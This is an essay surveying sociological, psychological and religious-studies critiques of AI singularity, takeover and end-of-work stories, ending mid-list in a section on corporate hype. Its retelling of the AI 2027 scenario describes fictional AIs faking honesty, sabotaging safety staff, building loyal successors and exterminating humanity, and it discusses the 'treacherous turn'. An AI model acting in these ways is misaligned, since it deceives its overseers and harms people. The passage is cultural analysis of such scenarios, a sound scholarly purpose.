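# Sociological and psychological critiques of stories about the AI singularity, superintelligence and the end of work

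## The stories and what it means to study them as cultural products

Popular accounts of the future of artificial intelligence mostly come in two kinds. In an AI takeover story, AI systems seize control from humanity, and often everybody dies. In an end-of-work story, AI soon removes most paid jobs, or at least most office jobs. Company heads, novelists, philosophers and professional forecasters have written such accounts, and some of the accounts have sold very well. Sociologists, psychologists, economists and scholars of religion have criticized them, and many of these critics are less interested in whether the predictions are right than in who makes them, who believes them and why.

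Three terms come up constantly in these stories. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but definitions differ, so two people who give a date for AGI may mean different things. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which self-improving AI makes change too fast for people to predict or control. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) found that some writers used the word for any technological change too rapid to foresee, and others for a literal point where speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers chose a meaning in between, a runaway process in which machines design better machines.

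### Two stories

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, with Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that runs month by month through 2027 and then in longer steps to 2035. It has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". They first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them, and then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome.

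The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. By March 2027 it has a system that codes better than its best engineers. By September it has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Training rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and for seeming honest, because nobody could check whether it was honest outside a narrow range of cases. Its goals become research, growth and influence, and it has no concern for people. OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company and government officials then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

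From there, humans gradually lose control. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes the best adviser that politicians and generals have ever had, and by 2028 the company has released it to the public. People lose their jobs, but Agent-5 manages the transition so well that they don't mind. American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own military to build robot factories and weapons very quickly. The AIs then bargain with each other and broker a peace under which a joint system, Consensus-1, replaces both AIs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds that people are in the way of its factories and solar panels, kills almost all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. By 2035 the Earth is covered in laboratories, and bioengineered human-like creatures sit in offices approving of everything they see.

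"AI 2027" is presented as a forecast, with predictive accuracy as its stated goal. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. The writers also call it one of many possible futures, and think events in 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI at publication, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

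The best-known version of the end-of-work story came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the AI laboratory that makes the Claude models. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. He imagined this happening in a booming economy, with cancer cured, growth at 10 percent a year, a balanced budget and a fifth of people without work. In Axios' account, the models keep improving while government says little and the public takes little notice. Then, almost overnight, employers realize how much money they could save. They stop opening new posts, stop filling vacant ones and finally replace the staff they have.

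Amodei has since retold the story with changes. In the interview, he had said that AI would "wipe out" half of entry-level jobs. In a January 2026 essay, excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that it would "disrupt" half of them, and that AI more capable than everyone might be only one or two years away. By May, Lichtenberg (2026) was reporting in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei had begun to change the narrative. In July, Fortune (2026) compared the original prediction with an essay by Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, who saw no material rise in American unemployment from AI.

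### Where the stories come from

Both stories date back at least to the 1960s. In *Will the computer outwit man*, Burck (1964) described public fears that computers would cause mass unemployment beyond anything free enterprise could handle, and that they would become so intelligent that most people would be left humiliatingly inferior. Burck thought the fear of mass unemployment was nonsense.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) set out the idea behind most later takeover stories. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought such a machine would more likely than not be built before 2000, and he opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building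 one early. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that much of the later literature is about.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The paper also links the singularity to the end of work. Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs, and he counted true technological unemployment among the symptoms of the approaching singularity.

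In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) told a much happier story, in which technology improves exponentially and people merge with it and live as long as they want. Kurzweil put the singularity in 2045, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) returned to the dangers in *Superintelligence*. The book's central comparison, according to the publisher's description, is that humans could come to depend on a superintelligence for their fate, as gorillas now depend more on humans than on themselves. Bostrom also described the "treacherous turn", in which an AI hides its intentions until nobody can stop it. Consensus-1 makes such a turn, replacing the older AIs in 2029 and killing nobody until mid-2030.

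In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bleakest of these texts and among the newest, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every person on Earth will die. They insist that they are not exaggerating for effect. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation that has studied the problem for over twenty years. Their publisher lists the book as an instant New York Times bestseller.

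The same idea, machines designing machines, ends in rescue in a text from 1965, near-immortality in one from 2005 and extinction in one from 2025. Since the idea alone does not determine the ending, something else must help to explain which ending a writer chooses and which one attracts readers. That is a reason to study these texts as more than arguments.

### The argument underneath

They do contain an argument, though, and it is easier to judge once it is out of the story. In a form close to the one Chalmers gave it, the intelligence-explosion argument goes:

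1. Intelligence is something one can compare across systems, so it makes sense to call a machine more intelligent than a person.
2. People will build AI about as intelligent as themselves.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
4. Designing AI is intellectual work, so this AI can design a better AI than people can, and the better one can design a better one still.
5. After enough rounds of this, there will be superintelligence.

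Chalmers qualified all of this with "absent defeaters", meaning unless disaster, loss of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. Chalmers also allowed centuries for step 2 and decades for each later stage, and in 2010 would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

A related argument explains why people who accept the steps often expect rapid progress. Suppose that AIs design computer chips, and that they double the speed at which they run every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Physics rules out infinite speed, as Chalmers says, but AIs may be able to get much faster before they reach the limit.

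Most of the doubt is about step 4. Even if a machine can improve on its designers once, the improvements may not keep coming at the same rate. If they get harder to find, so that each generation gains half as much as the last (say ten points on some scale, then five, then two and a half), the total gain never passes twenty and there is no explosion. *AI 2027* allows for some of this friction. Its 300,000 super-fast researchers speed up progress only about fiftyfold, because they have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

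A takeover story depends on the five steps and two more claims: that the superintelligence will have goals that conflict with ours, and that it will win. An end-of-work story requires only that AI do office tasks well and cheaply enough, and that employers be willing to replace workers with it. No machine has to redesign itself, so a good objection to the intelligence explosion may not apply to Amodei's prediction.

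These stories bear on current events. In late 2026 AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research there, the activity described in step 4, though people still supervise it. More than a billion people use AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now in the singularity", and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun this year. Whether they are right depends partly on which meaning of the word they had in mind.

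### What the critics study

Studying a text or story as a cultural product means asking who makes it, who takes it up and what social effects it has, apart from whether it is true. The label isn't an insult, and it also applies to weather forecasts and to essays that debunk the singularity.

A sociologist would first ask who made these stories. Besides Kokotajlo, the makers of *AI 2027* include a top-ranked forecaster, a former head of an AI policy group and a Harvard student. The popular blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging, and the team credits him with the fun parts and itself with the boring ones. *Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025) also lists a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in Anthropic. These people come from a few overlapping circles, and a sociologist would ask what standing a bold forecast gains them there. A sociologist would also ask who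 the intended audience was. Amodei said his aim was to jolt government and other AI companies into preparing, and he gave the interview after a day on stage promoting what Anthropic's models can do.

A story's social function is what it does for a group, such as binding members, raising money or conferring authority, whether or not anyone intends it. Kurzweil used the word "singularitarian" for a person who understands the singularity and has thought through what it means for their own life. A word like that can turn readers into members of a group. Stories can also change the thing they describe. In the same article that carried Amodei's warning, Axios disclosed that its own managers must explain why AI won't be doing a job before they can fill it. A company with that rule may hire fewer people whether or not AI can do the work.

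A psychologist asks what makes the story attractive or frightening to the person reading it. One attraction is Kurzweil's promise that our mortality will be in our own hands. Agent-5, an AI in *AI 2027*, is frightening in an old way, as the lovable and wise servant who was planning murder all along. Storytellers also consider what readers will believe. *AI 2027* leaves out an AI that can talk anyone into anything, partly because of doubts that it was possible and partly because such claims make readers sceptical. Agent-5 instead does ordinary lobbying very well.

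Explaining why people tell and believe these stories does not establish whether the stories are true. The explanation draws on evidence about funding, careers and audiences, and on experiments with readers. Judging whether the stories are true requires evidence about what AI systems can do, employment figures and the results of earlier forecasts, including the dates in *AI 2027*. For example, Amodei's company, Anthropic, stands to gain if employers believe that its models can do office work. Amodei has also proposed a tax on AI companies' revenue, perhaps 3 percent, and pointed out that it would be against his own interest. Both facts are relevant to his motives, but they provide no evidence about the unemployment rate.

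The critics make five main charges, and the defenders have one general reply:

- Some scholars hold that these are religious stories in secular form, in which a corrupt present ends in a final upheaval and a transformed world.
- Others say that the stories serve companies and investors, who gain money and influence when people believe that their product is about to become all-powerful.
- Critics of the movements around the AI laboratories argue that the stories carry one small social group's values and pass them off as humanity's.
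- On a psychological reading, the stories meet needs that have little to do with computers, such as the wish to escape death or to live at the decisive moment in history.
- People who know particular trades object that the forecasters do not know the work they say will vanish, much of which nobody has ever written down.
- Defenders answer that a belief's origins do not settle its truth, so a critic who has explained why people believe in superintelligence must still say which step of the argument is wrong.

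## The view that these are religious stories in secular form

In the early 2000s Robert Geraci, a graduate student in religious studies, needed a science to write about in his dissertation and chose robotics because everybody likes robots. He then found that roboticists were writing about immortality and the resurrection of the dead. In *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, he recalled that their writings were the most religious things he had read.

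Geraci named this body of writing "Apocalyptic AI". He argues that its writers reject the God of Judaism and Christianity but keep the plot of corruption, upheaval and transformation. Apocalypticism is the scholarly term for the belief that such an ending is near. The word "apocalypse" comes from the Greek for "revelation", and the people who first wrote apocalypses saw the ending as good news.

### Geraci's four features

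*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares ancient texts, including 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, with two books by Kurzweil and two by Hans Moravec, a pioneer of mobile robots whose ideas Kurzweil popularized. The ancient texts date from the second century BCE to the first century CE, when Greeks and then Romans ruled Israel, as Geraci explains in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an excerpt from one of his later books.

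The comparison starts with a world divided in two. The ancient texts divide it into heaven and earth, saints and sinners, angels and devils. Moravec and Kurzweil divide it into mind and body, and they treat the mind as the valuable part of a person and the body as something that holds it back.

Apocalyptic writers see a world divided between good and bad and think the good side is losing. Geraci calls their resulting misery alienation. The faithful in 1 Enoch complain that they hoped to be the head and have become the tail. Moravec complains that biology makes people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades of thinking. He called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death.

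Both stories then describe a new world. In Revelation, God makes a new heaven and a new earth. In Kurzweil's account, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns its "dumb" matter into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Moravec describes a similar process, which he calls the Mind Fire. God guarantees the ending in the ancient story, and evolution and the exponential growth of computing power guarantee it in the modern one. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that both endings have two stages. In the Christian story, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates the New Jerusalem. In the AI story, technology produces an earthly paradise before machines eliminate biological life.

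Finally, the inhabitants of the perfect world need new bodies. Sinful people could not live there, so God gives them glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to upload their minds, which means copying the pattern of a brain into a machine. Uploaded people would start out in robot bodies and later do without them, because in a virtual environment, Kurzweil wrote, "a virtual body will do just fine". They would also bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. Both writers think a person is a pattern and that a copy would therefore be as good as the original.

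Geraci mentions several ways in which the match is imperfect. Some authors in the group expect people to become cyborgs and keep their bodies. Most ancient believers objected only to sinful bodies.

### What Geraci concludes

Geraci's main conclusion is that religious themes give these books cultural authority, which attracts money and prestige. Two officials of the US National Science Foundation edited the proceedings of government-sponsored conferences at which many participants openly accepted the promises of Apocalyptic AI. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favor of a nanotechnology bill, and Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with doubling federal spending on nanotechnology. Singularity University, built on Kurzweil's ideas, opened at a NASA research park with money from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first graduate program.

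Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Congress can have many reasons to fund nanotechnology. Geraci cites a special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, although most of its contributors thought the singularity was centuries away or impossible. He counts it because the editors considered the subject worth the space, but by that standard an article debunking the idea would count as much as one endorsing it. When he visited the robotics institute where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed these ideas, and he accepts that robotics research mostly doesn't depend on them.

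In 2010 Geraci wrote that the promises matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they shape public debate and funding. His 2018 essay, *Engineering Prophecies*, went further and argued that the religious parallels call the forecasts into question, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. But he also granted that measured technical progress is better evidence than a vision in the night. His other objections did not depend on the religious parallels. He wrote that exponential growth cannot last, that resources run out, and that software that suggests replies to emails is far from a godlike machine. Geraci is the scholar who has done the most to document the parallels, but he does not think they settle the question. In the 2026 podcast he described himself as "on the fence" about superintelligence and not convinced that it was coming.

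### Singler's fieldwork

Geraci worked mainly from books. The anthropologist Beth Singler observed some of the believers in two places and concluded that anxiety underlies both their hopes and their fears.

Singler's example of hope was a two-day conference at a British university in 2016, run by a philosophical society that undergraduates had founded. Some 50 to 60 people came, mostly young white men, and men outnumbered women by about four to one. Many were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as aging and death. One speaker, whom Singler calls E, said that people had an ethical duty to end suffering in all sentient beings and that technology could make humans happier from birth. Speakers treated the Earth as disposable because they saw the future in space. Singler suggested to members that their search for one ultimate ethical rule sounded like talk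 about God, and they strongly denied it. She thinks that they may borrow religious language without noticing. That is possible, but her theory would fit whether members accepted or denied the comparison, so it needs other evidence.

Singler's example of despair came from LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking founded by Yudkowsky. In the forum's 2016 survey, 84 percent of those who answered the question about religion held no religious views. In 2010 a member called Roko had proposed that a future superintelligence, built to do as much good as possible, might torture everyone who had known it could exist but had not helped build it. The threat would give people a reason to build it sooner, and the superintelligence could torture even the dead by simulating them. Yudkowsky banned the topic and said the post had psychologically harmed some readers. Several members noticed that the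 idea, known as "Roko's Basilisk", resembled Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible penalty for unbelief is infinite. Others said they had heard the same idea in Sunday school.

This is a very good example of atheists reinventing hell, but it is not typical of AI takeover stories. In most of them, the AI has no interest in punishing anybody. Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, for example, kills people because they are in the way.

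Singler calls her approach an anthropology of anxiety, in which the researcher notes when people become afraid, describes the forms that the fear takes, and asks which parts of the culture supply those forms. When Boston Dynamics released a video of a humanoid robot leaping over obstacles, for example, people on Twitter immediately brought up the *Terminator* films. Singler attributes such reactions to "mind out of place", by analogy with the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who explained taboos about dirt as a response to matter out of place. People get nervous when they perceive a mind where they expected none. Singler also emphasizes that prophecies are calls to action and contain complaints about the present, which people miss if they ask only whether the prediction will come true. E told an audience of young academics to do more than write journal articles.

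Her account differs from Geraci's because fear of a mind out of place doesn't depend on Christianity, and someone who had never heard of Revelation could feel it.

### The longer history and the Rapture

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Christian hopes, among them the hope of recovering the perfection that Adam lost, had driven Western technology since the Middle Ages. A central figure in this history is Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into three ages and expected the last, an age of pure spiritual knowledge, to begin soon. Craftsmen improved their skills to help bring it about. Drawing partly on Noble, Ali recounts in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that Christopher Columbus shared Joachim's views and saw himself as a messianic figure who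 would help to free Jerusalem. Ali faults Geraci for leaving out Joachim, and with him the long Christian hostility to Islam.

Religious language also appeared early in computing. Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and titled his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* According to Arc's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, Wiener's main metaphor for artificial intelligence was the golem, a creature of Jewish mysticism that sacred text brings to life.

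Noble's history makes it easier to believe that AI writers inherited a religious plot, since it shows that people kept passing it on. It also makes the inheritance less damaging, because it shows that a project with religious motives can still succeed. Columbus reached land even though he thought he was helping to bring on the last days.

The best-known version of the comparison is the joking phrase "the rapture of the nerds". It likens people waiting for the singularity to the many American evangelicals who expect the Rapture, in which Christ lifts believers into the air before the disasters of the last days. The phrase is usually credited to the Scottish science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod, whose 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* has a character call the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used the later wording, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, as the title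 of a 2012 novel.

In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner (2012) compared Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, who co-wrote the evangelical bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970). Both expect a transformation within a generation and divide it into stages that they think people can know in advance. Lindsey suggested that everything could happen within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948. They disagree most about technology, which Lindsey thinks only makes things worse and Kurzweil thinks will cause nearly all of the transformation. God is present from the beginning in Lindsey's account, whereas something godlike appears only late in Kurzweil's. Cole-Turner offered two possible explanations for the similarities without choosing between them. Centuries of Christianity may have produced a culture that always expects a radically different future,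 or the technologists may be inventing a new religion.

### Doctrine, ritual and one church

In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, finds a full set of religious doctrines in tech culture: a god that engineers will build, prophets who announce it, a life without death, and a hell (Roko's Basilisk). He also interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who considers the resurrection of the dead and the singularity "the same thing". Cannon told him that Kurzweil would say God doesn't exist yet.

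There is less to say about ritual. Epstein mentions the hundreds of pills that Kurzweil takes every day in the hope of living until the machines arrive, but that may just be a health regimen. Singler's fieldwork offers a better candidate. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, can sign a pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income for the rest of their working lives. Singler calls this a secular tithe. But most religions ask much more of their members, and some of the donations go to charities that have nothing to do with AI.

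Only one group in this literature set out to be an AI church in the legal sense. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, founded Way of the Future in the 2010s and told the American tax authorities that it would worship "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He closed it in early 2021 and gave its remaining funds to the legal defense fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organization. The donation was a little over $172,000, a sum that had barely changed since 2017. In November 2023 he announced that he was restarting the church and said that "a couple thousand people" were joining him.

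Levandowski's church, Way of the Future, is weak evidence for the religious reading. Levandowski himself supplied the membership figure, the flat bank balance suggests that few people were giving money, and some commentators wondered whether the church was a parody or a tax arrangement. If many people who expect superintelligence wanted to worship a machine, a rich and well-connected founder should have been able to attract a large congregation. A defender of the religious reading can reply that these people don't need a church because their companies, forums and conferences already serve the same purpose. That may be true, but it would still mean that Way of the Future is not evidence for the reading.

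### Analogy and accusation in 2026

The religious comparison is now common, and some of the people it describes accept it. When a reporter for the Associated Press' *AI Apocalypse* (2025) asked Kurzweil whether AI was his religion, he eventually answered "Yes". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and now warns about their dangers, told the same reporter that AI "really is godlike".

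In 2026, scholars of religion discussed how to use the comparison between AI stories and religion in a forum on The Immanent Frame, a website about religion and secularism. In the forum's introduction, *Digital intervention*, J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen see AI as the latest chapter in Noble's religion of technology. They also worry that talk of a coming robot god distracts people from corporate power.

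In *Beginning the intelligence age*, published in The Immanent Frame, Suzanne van Geuns writes about the "intelligence age", Sam Altman's name for the era he says AI is opening. She notes the creed-like "we believe" in the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto and the claim, common to several such texts, that AI takes humanity where it was already going. The philosopher Émile Torres calls this a "secular religion" to expose it. Van Geuns thinks the term is "not a gotcha but a guidepost" for scholars, in this case directing them to how a text treats everything people have written and learned so far as mere preparation for a product that companies own and rent out by subscription.

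In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026), Nathalie Maréchal uses the comparison with religion as an accusation. She writes that an "AI cult" has captured the largest technology companies and wants to automate away human labor and replace democracy with the rule of a few billionaires. She links the cult to TESCREAL, Gebru and Torres's acronym for seven related movements. She says that believers expect "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings", although many people who forecast AGI expect only a system that can do roughly what people can do. "Cult" usually implies a group that controls its members and makes it hard to leave. Showing this would require evidence about recruitment, discipline and the experience of people who quit, not just strange beliefs about the future. Maréchal's political charges could be correct even if nobody involved belonged to a cult, and they are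 easier to check without the word.

Some people who take superintelligence seriously also describe the pursuit of it as religious. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI because he thinks it could be catastrophic, told the Associated Press that some companies were on a "pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God". He objects because he thinks they might succeed.

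In *The AI Apocalypse*, the essayist Ruby Thelot (2026) lays out six stages of a typical end-times story: a soiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. He fits the AI story to these stages and concludes directly from the resemblance that the warnings about AI should matter less to policymakers than to people who study buried, ancient fears. This inference needs testing, because a government that accepted it would have a reason to stop listening to the warnings.

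### Testing the comparison

One test is whether Geraci's features also appear in warnings that few people would call religious. The table also has rows for how soon the upheaval comes and how certain it is.

| Feature | Kurzweil | *AI 2027*, "race" ending | Nuclear war warnings | Climate warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A world split into good and bad | Yes, mind and body | Only in part | Not needed | Not needed |
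| A present that is already unbearable | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
| Upheaval within a generation | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes, but gradual |
| A guaranteed outcome | Yes | No | No | No, it depends on emissions |
| A better world afterwards | Yes | Not for people | No | No |
| New bodies | Yes | No | No | No |

Kurzweil's story fits the religious pattern nearly perfectly. The takeover story looks much more like a warning about nuclear war, in which something terrible may happen fairly soon, people could prevent it, and nothing good comes afterwards. Geraci calls Hollywood films about the end of the world "eschatological", or about last things, and says it is a mistake to call them apocalyptic because no new world follows the old one. By that definition, Yudkowsky and Soares's book is eschatological. Amodei's prediction about office jobs has even less in common with the Book of Revelation.

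Defenders of the religious reading could answer that the same people often believe both halves of the story. *AI 2027* also has a happier ending, and many who fear a badly built superintelligence expect wonders from a good one. Together, these views offer heaven or hell, depending on what people do now. This is a fair point, and it explains why the comparison feels right to so many readers, but powerful technologies often do have both very good and very bad uses.

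A purely secular forecast would give dates or probabilities that could turn out wrong. It would not guarantee an ending, give the universe a purpose or promise that the dead will return. By this standard, Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity is secular, but his claim that saturation with intelligence is "the destiny of the universe" is not. *AI 2027* mostly meets the standard, and its writers moved their dates when the evidence changed, though some apocalyptic movements have also moved theirs.

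Thelot's six stages are too loose to separate the two kinds of story. His secular example of the rescue is a team of scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, so an astronomer who warned of a real asteroid would fit much of the template and still be right. Lindsey taught that the fire and brimstone of the Bible were nuclear weapons, and the weapons were real even though he put them in a religious plot. The list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end that Thelot can point to doesn't help much either. Most of them came from religious traditions and had nothing to do with measurements of technology, and the list could never include a correct prediction of human extinction because nobody would be left to add it.

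Two stories can have the same plot because one writer borrowed from the other, because both answer the same human fears, or because any account of a huge change needs a before, a crisis and an after. A critic can also make the match look closer by choosing which features to compare. Geraci says that the desire to upload minds arises from the apocalyptic tradition, so he has to show borrowing. His best evidence comes from Japan, where Shinto and Buddhism allow objects a place in sacred life and priests have performed rites for new factory robots. The hope of escaping the body into a machine is less prominent there, though one would expect it to be equally prominent if the technology alone produced the story. But Japan differs from other countries in many ways besides religion, and Geraci himself calls the work on Japan "tentative first steps".

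Borrowing from religion is easiest to show where a detail has no technical reason to be there. Moravec and Kurzweil, for example, both promise the resurrection of the dead, which faster computers give no reason to expect. Geraci thinks that Moravec used biblical language on purpose, and Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest". The case that these two men borrowed from religion is good. The case is much weaker for Good's argument that a machine able to design machines could design better ones, because that argument doesn't rely on scripture and people can attack or defend it on its merits.

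Comparing these stories to religious ones is most useful for finding where writers have used a familiar ending in place of evidence. Geraci found one such place when he first read Moravec. Uploaded minds and superintelligent computers did not surprise him much, since he could see what Moravec was extrapolating from. He had trouble believing in the paradise in between, in which robots do all the work and everyone lives on shares in the robot companies. He could not see why the robots' owner would hand over the shares, and he still finds that harder to believe than superintelligence.

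## The view that the stories serve companies and investors

Geraci thought that religious themes gave AI writers cultural authority, which then attracted money. Other critics start from the fact that many of the people who talk about world-changing AI are selling it, and ask how the talk affects sales, share prices and laws. Some suspect deliberate deceit, while the more careful ones think the stories would help companies even if every executive believed them.

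### How a promise becomes a requirement

The careful version of this view draws on the sociology of expectations, which studies how claims about a technology's future affect what people do now. Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of technology, laid much of the groundwork in his 1993 study *Promising Technology*. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), which he co-wrote, surveys the field.

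In van Lente's account, an engineer or a company first says that a technology could do something valuable. If enough people believe it, the promise joins a shared agenda. Funding agencies write it into their programs, companies hire for it, and researchers learn to describe their work in its terms. The promise then becomes a requirement, because people who have staked money or careers on it have to deliver it, and even people who doubt it can't safely ignore it when their rivals may turn out to be right.

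The fact that a promise steers investment doesn't make it false, and may help make it true. In 1965, for example, the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chip companies later built the doubling into their joint plans, and each had to keep up because it expected the others to. The forecast, known as Moore's law, held for decades, partly because the industry had organized itself around it.

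Sociologists use "promise" in an unusual sense here, as the linguist Brigitte Nerlich explains in Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises* (2017). In ordinary speech, a person who promises something takes on an obligation. Sociologists use the word for any picture of the future that leads other people to act, for example by investing. One of them said that David Keith, who studies ways to cool the planet artificially, had promised that it would be cheap and easy. Keith was puzzled, since he didn't think anyone could predict exactly what would happen, and his book went on to describe the dangers. In the sociologists' sense, a text can count as a promise even if it is full of warnings.

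Promoters may also oversell a technology because it can take decades to arrive and they must keep convincing new audiences in the meantime (Joly and Le Renard, 2021). The Expectations Network, a group of scholars who have worked on these questions since 2002, finds that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the eventual results.

OpenAI's history shows how promises about artificial general intelligence (AGI) can lead to spending. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), the company brought the term AGI into the mainstream in 2018, when it declared that its mission was to make sure AGI benefited everyone. In 2020 its researchers reported that larger models performed better, which suggested that the way to pursue AGI was to buy more computing power. ChatGPT's success made this approach credible, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced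 a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI. The two companies reportedly set a financial benchmark for AGI of at least $100 billion in profits. In 2025 President Trump endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion data center project that its supporters justified by the need to keep up in the AI race, and in April OpenAI raised up to $40 billion from investors.

This sequence fits van Lente's account well, but investors may have been responding to a product that worked. People have made grand promises about fusion power for much longer, but it has attracted far less private money, which suggests that results mattered a great deal.

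### Two studies of AGI talk

Belsunces Gonçalves calls the AGI promise "deep hype", meaning a promise to transform civilization at some indefinite time. Because the time is indefinite, nobody can easily show that the promise has failed, and funding can continue. Ordinary hype is about a particular breakthrough or product and fades when people are disappointed. Belsunces Gonçalves sorts what AI leaders leave open in their statements into nine "uncertainties". Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it will be for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

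On this account, the lack of an agreed definition of AGI is useful to companies because investors with very different hopes can back the same one. "Sociotechnical fictions" supply the missing detail with imagined futures that people mistake for technical knowledge because they come from technical people. Critics also regard warnings of extinction as "wishful worries", imagined threats that draw attention away from urgent problems and let executives pose as guardians.

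The argument about time is weak. Belsunces Gonçalves cites Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, who in 2011 gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. Anyone who settles on a definition of AGI can check whether it has arrived by then. The paper also treats AGI as almost entirely speculative, which was easier to defend in August 2025 than now. Vitalik Buterin (2026) points out in *Contra Scott on SURA* that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024 and are proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

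The method also has problems. Belsunces Gonçalves gives no rule for choosing the statements, so readers can't tell whether a different selection would have looked less vague. The paper dates the open letter calling for a pause in AI training to six days after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, but the letter came out in March. The most serious problem is that the paper counts hopes and fears, near dates and distant ones, and calls for regulation and attacks on it all as deep hype, so the term seems to cover almost anything an AI executive could say about the future.

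In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) uses a narrower and clearer method, closely reading two essays from autumn 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000). Barkett treats them as attempts to create a sociotechnical imaginary, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's term for a shared, publicly performed vision of the future that a technology should bring. Jasanoff and Kim first studied such visions in nations, such as South Korea with its plans for nuclear energy. Barkett extends the idea to companies, which can shape these visions without answering to voters.

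Barkett finds four rhetorical operations in both essays:

- In "self-exemption", the writer disowns prophecy and then prophesies. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to predict doubled lifespans and a lasting victory for liberal democracy.
- "Teleological naturalization" makes AGI look like the next stage of history and hides the decisions behind it. Altman moves from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age and sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked".
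- "Qualified acknowledgment" means admitting a risk and moving on. Altman gives job losses one paragraph, in which he observes that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
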